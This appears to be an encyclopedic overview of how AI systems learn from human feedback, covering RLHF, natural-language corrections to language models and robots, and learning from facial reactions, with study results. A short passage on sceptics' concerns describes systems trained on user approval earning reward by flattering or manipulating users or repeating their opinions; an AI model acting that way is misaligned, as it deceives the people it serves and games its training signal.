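# Learning from natural-language corrections, human reactions and questions put to people

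## Kinds of human feedback and how a system learns from them

In machine learning, human feedback is information from a person about how well a system did or what it should do instead. Training uses this information to change the behaviour of chatbots, robots and software agents. The feedback is usually just a score or a choice between two outputs. People give one another richer feedback. They explain what went wrong, wince or frown without meaning to teach, and answer when a learner asks before trying something risky. Researchers have built training methods on each of these, and they disagree about how much the extra information helps and whether it is safe to train on.

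### Learning by trial and reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At every step, the thermostat senses the temperature and takes one of two actions, turning the heater on or off. It earns a numerical reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks the action from the temperature is the policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the actions that led to more reward more likely over repeated attempts, until the policy is something like "on below 70, off otherwise". One complete attempt, such as a day of switching, is a rollout.

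A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, fits the same scheme. The policy is the neural network, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is usually one prompt and its finished answer.

Lambert's thermostat receives a reward at every step, which makes learning easy. Suppose instead that the owner comes home in the evening and says only whether the house was comfortable. The thermostat switched the heater forty times that day, and one bad switch at noon left the room cold until three. If the owner says "no", that answer applies equally to all forty switches. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of them made the house uncomfortable.

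The problem is much bigger for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. A model's solution to a hard competition problem can run past 30,000 tokens, and in one reported set-up, agents working on software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The reward often comes once, at the end. Common training methods then give every token the same share of it, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Training can still pick out the bad call by averaging over many attempts, since attempts that contain it fail more often, but it needs many attempts to do so.

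### RLHF in brief

A program can check a room's temperature, but nobody has a formula for a tactful letter. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the reward from people instead. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by showing it good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. Finally they use RL to push the language model toward answers that score high, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model rests on a formula known as Bradley–Terry:

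P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead for A predicts that 73% of people choose A, and a three-point lead predicts 95%.

The idea is older than chatbots. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of agents playing Atari games, and in 2022 OpenAI applied the three-step recipe to instruction-following language models with InstructGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train models with rewards from a program that checks the answer. People's judgments matter most where no such program exists, and there the limited information in those judgments is a problem.

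### What one comparison can convey

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It carries the full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the reward model already gives answer A a 90% chance of winning, the vote carries about 0.47 bits on average. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, observe that a right-or-wrong reward also provides only one bit for a whole rollout, with very little information about what failed or how to fix it. They describe written comments as more informative than a score and easier to provide than a full demonstration of the task.

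A vote between two answers doesn't record the reason for the preference or how strong it was, as *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Some developers do ask about strength. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, training still reduced their answers to a win or loss. The vote is also only relative, so one answer wins even when both are wrong.

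In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected both choices and written comments from the same people. For each Reddit post, a paid annotator chose between two machine-written summaries, then wrote a free-form comment on the most important shortcoming of a third. The choice shows only which summary the annotator preferred, whereas in the comment the annotator can name a fact that the summary left out. Even the choices were noisy, with annotators agreeing with one another only 70% of the time on a selected sample.

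A one-bit preference label can carry less than one bit of information about quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models an annotator with limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's) equal η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in quality that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention reaches that difference, and η is a default leaning, for instance toward whichever answer has the familiar format. If β and η are both zero, the vote is a fair coin flip, with a full bit of randomness and no information about quality. A near-even split can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious fault which few people noticed. Standard reward modelling treats the answers as about equal in both cases.

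Low attention also increases the number of votes needed. By Xing's bound, picking the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes when βΔ is 1, and at least 325 if attention drops to a tenth of its level.

Uneven attention can even make the final ranking wrong. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B's advantage over C is easy to spot, so 88% prefer B to C. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because the lopsided win over C pulls B's score up. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, Xing found patterns that no single set of scores can reproduce, beyond what chance would explain. But a single set of scores loses only about 0.003 bits per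 comparison by missing these patterns, and pooling many different voters and prompts could also produce them. Not recording why annotators prefer an answer seems to lose more.

### Deliberate or not, offered or requested

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Two distinctions from this scheme separate the kinds that researchers argue about most: whether the person means to give feedback, and whether the person offers it unprompted or the system requests it.

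| Feedback | Deliberate? | Offered or requested? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | Yes | Requested | Which one is better |
| A thumbs-down | Yes | Offered | The answer was bad |
| "This is wrong because…" | Yes | Offered by a user, requested from a paid annotator | The fault, sometimes the fix |
| A frown | No | Offered, in that nobody asked | Something displeased, perhaps |
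| A follow-up message | Partly: the user wants the task done and is not trying to teach | Offered | Often what the last answer lacked |
| An answer to the system's question | Yes | Requested | What to do next |

The boundaries between these kinds of feedback are not sharp. A frown becomes deliberate if a researcher asks people to teach with facial expressions, as some early studies did. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by telling participants only that a camera was recording their reactions for research.

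How representative feedback is depends partly on whether the system requests it or people volunteer it. When the system asks, it chooses what people judge, whereas volunteers choose for themselves, and few people volunteer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the data on software developers behind *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), such ratings appeared in 0.6% of interactions, because people had little reason to interrupt their work. Metz and colleagues add that people who do click probably feel strongly, so the ratings over-represent the very good and the very bad. A missing rating may mean agreement or nothing at all. Asking more often would supply more ratings, but earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite suggests that frequent requests can annoy users.

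Human input also differs in timing. *Feedback by Design* (2026) distinguishes a prompt, which is meant to prevent an error before the model acts, from feedback, which is used to judge the response afterwards. An answer to a learner's question is more like a prompt, because it can arrive before the learner makes an error.

Deliberate comments also differ in how much information they contain. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three levels. In one example, a database command should delete inactive users but deletes every user because a condition is missing. A person could reply only that the command is wrong, add that it deletes all the accounts, or, most helpfully, supply the missing condition.

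To learn from feedback, a system must determine which piece of behaviour the feedback is about and how good or bad that behaviour was. This is nearly automatic for a thumbs-down under an answer. A frown leaves both open, since the person may be reacting to something that happened a moment ago or to something else in the room. A comment such as "the date in the second paragraph is wrong" identifies the exact phrase, which settles much of the credit assignment, the problem of matching feedback to behaviour. Metz and colleagues describe a simple approach that loses this detail because it classifies each comment only as positive, neutral or negative.

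### Two meanings of "implicit feedback"

Researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean two different things. Cui and colleagues use it for facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other signals that people give without intending to communicate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use it for what users type next in a conversation with a chatbot, such as a request to add an axis label missing from the first plot. Chang and colleagues use it in both senses, for the gaze and mouse movements recorded in their own experiment and for people's edits, clicks and replies in their review of earlier work. Metz and colleagues call feedback implicit if a system needs an extra step to interpret it, so their category includes both ordinary language and brain signals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoid the phrase and call users' follow-ups "naturally occurring feedback".

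Confusing reactions with chat remarks does harm, because success in interpreting users' messages is no evidence that a system can interpret their faces through a camera. A *reaction* is a bodily signal that the person doesn't mean as teaching: an expression, a glance, a tone of voice, a brain response or a mouse movement. A *chat remark* is something a user says in the next message that reveals whether the last answer helped them.

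Liu and colleagues follow a scheme that sorts users' feedback in chat into five types: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and how to correct it, asks for missing information, or praises the answer. Many follow-up messages fit none of these types and just move on to the next task. Others look like corrections but give new information about the user. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, the model has no reason to make every future recipe vegan.

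### Four views, and where they part

One group of researchers believes a system can learn far more from a person's explanation of what to change than from a score, so training should use the explanation itself.

Others would use the reactions people already give. For example, people scowl at robot vacuums, so a system that could read those scowls could learn from them without any extra effort from people.

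A third camp wants the system to ask before exploring. Learning by trial and error means making mistakes, so when a mistake would be irreversible, the learner should first consult a mentor, a person (or a stand-in for one) who can tell it what to do.

Sceptics distrust any signal that a system can earn by influencing people. If training rewards a system when its user is pleased, the system can earn that reward by flattering or manipulating the user, which may be easier than doing the job well.

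The three constructive proposals are compatible. A household robot could take spoken corrections, pause when its owner grimaces, and ask before it puts an unfamiliar cleaner on an antique table. The sceptics' worry applies to such a robot too, and to the humble thumbs-down. What divides the camps is mostly a set of questions that experiments can address:

1. Does a written comment teach a model more than a score, or would more scores do as well?
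2. Do chat remarks make a model better, given that users write them for their own purposes?
3. Can a system read gaze, voices, faces and brain signals reliably enough to learn from them outside a laboratory?
4. Does training on users' approval in fact produce flattery and manipulation?
5. Do systems ask at the right moment, and can people keep answering with care as the questions pile up?

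## The case for explanations that say what to change

Advocates of language feedback argue that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out what was wrong with an action. A kitchen robot might carry a knife across the room and get a thumbs-down from its owner. If eight features of the scene could each have made the action bad, such as the robot's speed, the height of the knife, the wet floor or the blade pointing at a child, the robot can't tell from the thumbs-down which one did. If the owner says "that was wrong because the knife points at the child", only one is left. Picking one of eight equally likely causes takes three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), and a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one.

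In principle the robot could find the cause from verdicts alone, using three well-designed tests that each vary half of the features still in doubt. But a household robot can't arrange scenes to suit its tests. Features also tend to occur together. For example, a hurried robot in a busy kitchen is often near a child. And some of the tests would mean pointing a knife at the child again.

The sentence also applies to new scenes. A robot that understands "points at" and "child" can apply it to a different child in the garden, and perhaps to a pair of scissors. How a thumbs-down applies in the garden depends on which feature of the original scene the robot treats as the mistake. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an essay by the researchers behind one of the main training methods, illustrates this with a runner. If a person prefers one attempt to another, the learner can't tell whether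 that's because the runner reached the goal or because it ran to the right. The essay adds that people have long used language to cooperate, and that language models learn from human text. The words in a comment therefore already reflect distinctions that matter to people.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to rule out irrelevant features. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and learns what the person wants from demonstrations, or example movements. Nineteen numbers describe each moment, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. A demonstration that curves around the laptop has many possible explanations. The person may want the arm to stay away from the laptop, stay close to them, or simply move in curves. When the demonstration comes with the sentence "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks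 which of the nineteen numbers matter. Training then adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes.

In simulation and on a real arm, this method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods and needed up to 4.7 times less data. The earlier methods also used the sentence, but only as an extra input, so the gain seems to come from using the sentence to eliminate features, much as in the knife example.

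Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how large the advantage can get. In one example, a learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S candidate statements for each step. It submits a complete solution, receives feedback and tries again. They measure difficulty by the longest possible series of attempts in which feedback on earlier attempts still leaves the reward of each new one uncertain. This roughly indicates how many tries the learner may need.

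| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | With 5 steps and 10 candidates for each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step went wrong first | S × L | 50 |
| The correct version of that step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner that gets only a right-or-wrong verdict has to keep guessing whole solutions until one is entirely correct. If someone points out the first bad step, it can fix the steps one at a time. The gap between the two kinds of feedback is this wide partly because the right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for a solution that is mostly right. A reward that counted correct steps would narrow it a good deal.

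Advocates also hope for a safety benefit. In RLHF, the model learns to raise a score by whatever means work, which may include repeating the user's opinions. In a comment, a person can specify the change they want, at each step of the work if necessary, and training can aim directly at that change. The essay presents the safety benefit only as a possibility. It depends partly on whether training on good examples is safer than RL, which safety researchers were still debating.

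### Praise, instructions and descriptions

How much a comment narrows things down depends on what it is about. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) distinguish three types of comment in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. An evaluative comment judges what the learner did, such as "bad move". An imperative comment tells the learner what it should have done, such as "you should have carried it point down". A descriptive comment tells the learner which features are good or bad, such as "I don't want blades pointing at children". Descriptive comments transfer most easily to other scenes because they don't depend on what the learner did in this one.

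To learn from all three, Sumers and colleagues reduce each comment to a number for how positive it is and a list of the features it concerns. They then look for feature weights that explain the numbers:

positivity = f · w + noise

Here f marks the features the comment concerns, and w holds the value the teacher places on each feature. For "good job", f marks everything the learner just did, so the praise applies to all of it. For "the light-blue squares are high valued", f marks only light-blue squares.

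In an online game, one player, the learner, steered a robot around a field and collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, without seeing the values. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. Across 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds contained evaluative comments, 34% descriptive ones and only 6% imperative ones. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. This makes sense, since a learner who is already doing well mostly needs to know to carry on.

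Sumers and colleagues then gave their best artificial learner only one type of comment at a time. It reached 58% of the maximum score from descriptions, 50% from evaluations and 32% from imperatives. Descriptions taught more than plain praise and criticism, but by much less than the bit-counting suggests. Over many rounds, praise for different collections of shapes also reveals which shapes are valuable.

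The lead also depended on how the learner interpreted the descriptions. The best learner treated any feature the teacher left out as irrelevant, and it interpreted "pink circles" on its own as praise for pink circles. A more literal learner without these assumptions scored only 41% from the same kind of comment.

### Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Language models made it possible to train on comments without a hand-built list of features. Scheurer and colleagues gathered their comments on Reddit summaries to test such a method, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). One round has five steps:

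1. A language model drafts a summary of a post.
2. A person comments on the draft's most important shortcoming.
3. A model reads the post, the draft and the comment, and writes five new versions.
4. A model judges whether each version is an improvement that uses the comment, and picks the one for which it gives "yes" the highest probability.
5. The developers fine-tune a language model on the chosen version, showing it only the post.

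In the last step, the model isn't given the comment, so it has to learn to make its first draft the kind of summary the commenter wanted. Developers can repeat the round with new drafts and comments, although the main experiment used only one round.

Scheurer and colleagues interpret this recipe as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence. The model before fine-tuning is the prior belief about what a summary looks like, the comments are the evidence, and the fine-tuned model approximates the revised belief. Two of them, Tomasz Korbak and Ethan Perez, had already helped show that RLHF can be interpreted the same way, so in theory both methods update a prior belief but use different evidence.

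The mathematics starts from an ideal distribution in which better summaries are more likely:

p*(x) ∝ exp(β R(x))

In this formula x is a summary, R is its quality, and β sets how strongly quality counts. Nobody can sample from p* directly, so ILF samples rewrites instead and, in theory, weights each one by p*(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability that drafting, commenting and rewriting would produce x. Dividing by q keeps the model from favouring a summary just because the procedure produces it often.

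Nobody can calculate q either, so Scheurer and colleagues treat it as the same for every rewrite, arguing that high-quality human comments make all the rewrites equally good. They also let β go to infinity, which puts all the weight on the rewrite with the highest score and leads to steps 4 and 5. Treating q as constant is a strong assumption, because it removes the term that would have corrected for any bias in the rewriting model, such as a tendency to pad its summaries.

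### What the 2023 results showed

Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow a comment. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes sentences containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones from each. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time, and smaller ones less than 2%.

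They then trained on comments about 5,000 Reddit posts. The dataset and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. Evaluators compared each model's summaries with summaries that people had written:

| How the summaries were made | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The drafting model, without further training | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the original drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
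| Fine-tuning on the chosen rewrites (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, plus a ranker that picks the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The ranker in the last row is a reward model that learned from people's choices between two summaries. With it, the system performed as well as human writers, but most of the improvement came from the ranker. Applied to 64 summaries from the untrained drafting model, it beat every fine-tuned model that had no ranker, including ILF. That comparison somewhat favors the ranker, because generating 64 candidates for every post takes far more computing than generating one. Still, comments and choices together did better than either alone, which suggests that they contained different information.

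The comments themselves made a fairly small difference to how often evaluators preferred the rewrites. When Scheurer and colleagues told the model to improve its draft without a comment, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with the comment, and to 69.1% with the selection step added. The comment had a clearer effect on the specific fault the annotator had complained about. Rewrites fixed it 30.8% of the time without the comment, 49.6% with it, and 57.4% with both the comment and the selection step.

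The selection step was weak too. The rewrite it chose beat a random one only 56% of the time, with a margin of error of three points, while the longest of the five rewrites won 65% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues kept the model-based selector because a preference for length suits this task and might fail on others.

These were the limits of 2023 models. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models below roughly 50 billion parameters could not understand a critique and act on it. Two or three years later, researchers treat that ability as a basic component. Hwang and colleagues use GPT-4o to decide which features a sentence is about, and newer robot systems use language models to turn spoken remarks into working code. Some newer training methods apply reinforcement learning directly to text feedback, and others look for corrections in ordinary chat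 logs, which avoids paying annotators. Getting useful comments is now a much bigger problem than getting a model to understand them.

### Correcting robots in words

On a robot, somebody or something has to turn the words into movement. People can also correct a robot by pushing it, and a push is precise about movement but vague about purpose. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two. Suppose a driver turns the wheel of a semi-autonomous car to get away from a traffic cone. The turn also changes the car's position in its lane and its distance from a puddle, so a system that learns from the turn alone adjusts its view of all three. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model picks out the cone, estimates how much more the driver cares about it than the car assumed, and attaches a confidence to the estimate. For each feature i, the car then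 updates its weight θ:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + aᵢ · ΔΦᵢ + bᵢ · μᵢ

ΔΦ is how much the driver's turn changed the feature, and μ is the change that the language model inferred from the sentence. A clear sentence makes b large and a small, so the update depends mostly on the words. A vague sentence, such as "Be careful", gives the physical correction more influence. If the sentence doesn't concern a feature, both a and b are small and the feature's weight hardly changes.

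In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering corrections alone and 0.08 with words added. Fifteen non-experts then tried the system with a real steering wheel. They ranked the combined version above steering alone and words alone, and it learned their goal more accurately than either. With simulated speakers, whose sentences matched the features neatly, words alone had done almost as well as the combination, but many of the non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't refer to any feature the car was tracking.

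*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a one-sentence correction can help a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts the correction into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds that small adjustment to the network's output during the window, without changing the network.

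Researchers moved the base of a real robot arm and tested it with and without written corrections. In each of two set-ups, corrections raised the arm's successes at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 attempts to 30 in 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. Corrections didn't help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, where successes stayed at 0 in 30.

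Kwon and colleagues could predict the failures on shirts and boxes because they had sorted the mistakes of two such networks in simulation. The robot chose the right target but got the distance or force wrong, which a push can repair, in only 22–23% of the failing instructions. In about half, it misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image when "the middle bowl" meant the middle of the row. In the rest, it picked the wrong object or gave up partway through a longer task. So for more than 70% of failing instructions, the person may know exactly what is wrong but have no way to tell the robot. The robot also learns nothing permanent, and each new task needs a new sentence.

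Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, built a system that addresses both problems. A language model writes the program that controls their robot, and the program calls tools for vision, grasping and motion planning. When an attempt fails, a person says something like "grasp the cup from the top". The model compares the remark with a record of what the program did and rewrites the code. It also saves the lesson as a short written rule or code pattern, which it reads before every later task. Because the correction changes the program, it can alter the target or the plan as well as the size of a movement.

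After up to five attempts with an expert's corrections, the system succeeded in 81% of trials on average across eight tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth. π0.5, one of the strongest ready-made vision-language-action models, averaged 36%, though it received no corrections.

A study with six participants tested whether the lessons last. Each person first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then asked it to stand a box upright on a shelf. Without help on the second task, the robot failed for all six participants when it lacked the saved lessons and succeeded for four when it had them. When participants could correct it on that task, the saved lessons cut the average number of requests for help from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. Six people is very few, and the two tasks were similar by design, but the corrections were clearly useful beyond the situation that prompted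 them.

### Comments cost more than clicks

A person can choose between two answers with a click, whereas a useful comment takes reading, thought and typing. The essay on ILF concedes that comparisons are much easier to collect. It also points out that a reward model, once fitted to people's choices, can score any number of new answers without further human work, while in ILF each comment improves one draft and the next round needs new comments. The essay expresses a belief that language feedback could become more sample-efficient as models and datasets grow, but acknowledges that it has not shown this.

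Comments take time to write, but fewer of them may be enough. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) found that training with human comments was more effective and needed fewer samples than training on demonstrations alone. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), training on textual feedback matched PPO, a common RL algorithm, on summarization with 20% of the samples. The robot studies show that reuse also helps. A minute of writing is more worthwhile if it fixes ten attempts, and even more so if the robot stores the correction.

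Another answer is to have a machine write the comments. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small model to criticise the answers of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. They rewarded the small model when GPT-3's revised answer came closer to a reference answer. Revisions based on its critiques scored up to 10% higher on measures of text similarity than revisions based on those of other automatic critics. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, had GPT-4 identify the productive steps in a simulated agent's attempt, then trained a smaller model to do the same. When agents in unfamiliar environments imitated the steps that the smaller model labelled productive, their task completion rate rose by 3.5 to 12 percentage points.

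*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a free-form writer. The rules use quantities such as the distance to an object to assemble a label from stock phrases about progress, the quality of the action and how to move next. A separate network learns to predict these labels, and training then steers the robot's policy toward actions that would get the same label as an expert's action. On eight simulated tasks, this method beat methods that compress the same kind of data into scores. This is good evidence that text can work as a training signal without first being turned into a number.

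But part of the original argument doesn't apply to machine-written comments. The owner's remark about the knife was valuable because the owner knew something that the robot didn't. A rule contains only what its programmer thought of, and a model's critique contains only what the model can already see or infer.

For physical tasks, it still matters whether a person or a model writes the corrections. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same videos of failed attempts and had it write the same kind of correction, with up to ten tries. Its corrections repaired none of the failures, while those written by people repaired 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks. When Chen and colleagues replaced their human corrector with a vision-language model, average success fell from 81% to 38%. The model did as well as the person on two simple pick-and-place tasks but never succeeded on three harder ones,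 including finding a banana under a cloth.

Better models and prompts may close part of this gap, since Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small model, with only simple prompts. But they doubt that a stronger model would be enough, citing tests in which the much newer GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot directly, seemed to understand its tasks but still misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections. A person who watches a gripper close two centimetres too high can tell how large the miss was and when it happened.

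### When the commenter is wrong about the cause

The second objection is more serious. The more precisely a comment identifies a cause, the more damage it does if that cause is wrong. Suppose the knife was pointing at the wall and the real danger was the wet floor. A thumbs-down would still be correct, because the action was bad, and it would leave the true cause among the eight candidates. The comment "Wrong because the knife points at the child" would remove the true cause from the list, so the robot would learn a rule that didn't apply and keep crossing wet floors.

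Xu and colleagues assume in their proofs that feedback is unbiased. Individual comments may be noisy, but on average the true account of the problem must fit them at least as well as any other account. This assumption allows for random mistakes, but it fails when a person always blames the most visible fault or when a whole group of annotators shares a misconception.

ILF has little protection against a mistaken comment. Its selector scores a rewrite on whether it uses the comment, without checking whether the comment is right, so a rewrite based on a confident misdiagnosis can score well and go into the training data. Indirect evidence suggests that the quality of comments matters a lot. In an earlier study, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, and 100 of them were enough for the method to beat the model that wrote the drafts. With 100 comments from paid annotators, the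 method did worse than that model. The researchers suspect that this is largely because their own comments had often spelled out what the new summary should contain.

A correction based on a correct diagnosis can still do harm when it is applied to attempts that don't need it. In simulation, Kwon and colleagues had a robot put a mug in a microwave and close the door. They wrote a one-sentence correction after watching a failure, then applied it to all 50 attempts, including the 41 that would have succeeded without it. The correction fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail, so total successes fell from 41 to 38.

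A second source of information can catch some of these mistakes. When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues give a language model the person's demonstration and the shortest possible path. If the demonstration detours around the table, the person probably meant the table. Abi Nader and colleagues rely on the physical correction when the words are unclear.

Both defences work better against vague remarks than against confident but mistaken ones. The car's update rule gives the steering correction less weight when the sentence is clear, so a clear but mistaken sentence would override correct steering by the driver. Chen and colleagues give their model a record of what the program did along with each remark. This record is a more independent check, since it might show that the drawer had not opened far enough when the person blames the grasp.

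Plain verdicts can also serve as a check on comments, which is one reason to collect both. A person who misjudges why a summary is bad may still recognise the better of two summaries, and that is all the ranker in the ILF experiment needed to learn. This only works while people can recognise the better result. The essay on ILF acknowledges that language feedback, like RLHF, has this problem once a model's work becomes too hard for people to assess, and suggests giving commenters AI assistants to help them find faults.

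## The case for learning from people's faces

People grimace at machines without effort, whether or not the machines can learn from it, while a useful comment can take a minute to write. A robot that could interpret its owner's face would get feedback on almost everything the owner watched it do, even after the owner had grown tired of teaching. Cui and colleagues expect reactions to be harder to interpret than deliberate feedback and less informative over the same stretch of time, and they see reactions as a complement to deliberate teaching.

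### TAMER and the shortage of feedback

The experiments with faces grew out of TAMER, a method for training an agent with button presses. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch a simulated agent and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that estimates how the trainer would score action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each press moves the estimate toward the score the trainer gave.

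Ordinary RL adds up rewards far into the future, but a TAMER agent seeks only immediate approval. Knox and Stone reason that a trainer who understands the task has already thought about the consequences. In Tetris, for example, a good trainer gives negative feedback as soon as a piece is badly placed, although the placement may not cause trouble until ten pieces later.

This makes credit assignment much easier, but people still take a moment to respond. In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a press came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it was about, with every delay in that range equally likely. A press that arrives just as an action ends therefore gives that action no credit. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

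Nine people trained Tetris agents. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the four automatic methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. Two of those methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents any further.

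Later TAMER studies also found that trainers gave plenty of feedback early on and very little afterwards. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tried to keep trainers involved by having the agent choose worse moves when the trainers gave feedback less often. This seemed to produce more feedback from trainers who had already taught their agents to play fairly well, though the groups were small and the difference was only marginally significant. But across all trainers, these agents learned less than agents that always chose the move with the highest estimate. Frustration may have made the trainers' feedback worse, or feedback on bad moves may do little to help an agent choose among good ones.

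Another of their experiments is more encouraging about feedback that people don't mean as teaching. They told 27 people that an agent was learning from their button presses and told another 30 to critique a recording. The second group gave feedback about as often as the first, even though they didn't think they were teaching, and agents learned about equally well from both groups. But both groups had agreed to sit and press buttons, so the result may not hold for frowns, which people make without being asked.

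### Adding faces to the buttons

The first systems to learn from faces were small demonstrations. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, trained an agent to predict future reward from a camera image of its user's face. Preliminary results from a single, well-trained user suggested that the agent could adapt to changing preferences with little deliberate feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) describes a demonstration in which a neural network classified the person's expression and the agent treated the result as positive or negative TAMER feedback. If the network classifies displeasure as pleasure, the agent learns the opposite of what the person wanted.

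Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues ran a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam (*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They recruited 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, and had usable data from 498. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their face. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, and showed some a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of family or friends in the same room. In fact, only the visitors' keypresses trained the agents, because interpreting faces accurately in real time was too difficult. As in earlier studies, keypresses increased at first and then fell sharply.

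Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict each keypress from the two seconds of video around it. They used about 207,000 keypresses and tested the network only on people outside its training data. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Condition | Visitors | Keypresses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Keys and deliberate expressions | 100 | 70% |
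| Keys only, with a leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Keys and deliberate expressions, with a leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

Predictions were most accurate when people had a reason to exaggerate. Visitors moved their faces more when they thought their expressions counted, and more still when they were competing. The 66% in the first row is the best guide to what a system could learn from people who aren't exaggerating, though even those people were concentrating on training an agent.

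Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from such predictions by replaying the recorded training sessions with the predicted feedback in place of the real keypresses. In the first three conditions, the agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, the score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for an agent that received the true positive and negative keypresses. Both scores are low, given that finishing one level earns 100 points. One reason is that visitors went on to teach tricks that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and the agents partly unlearned how to run to the end of the level. Agents recovered when they also received a weight for each keypress. A face-reading system might therefore do better if it estimated how pleased someone was as well as whether they were pleased.

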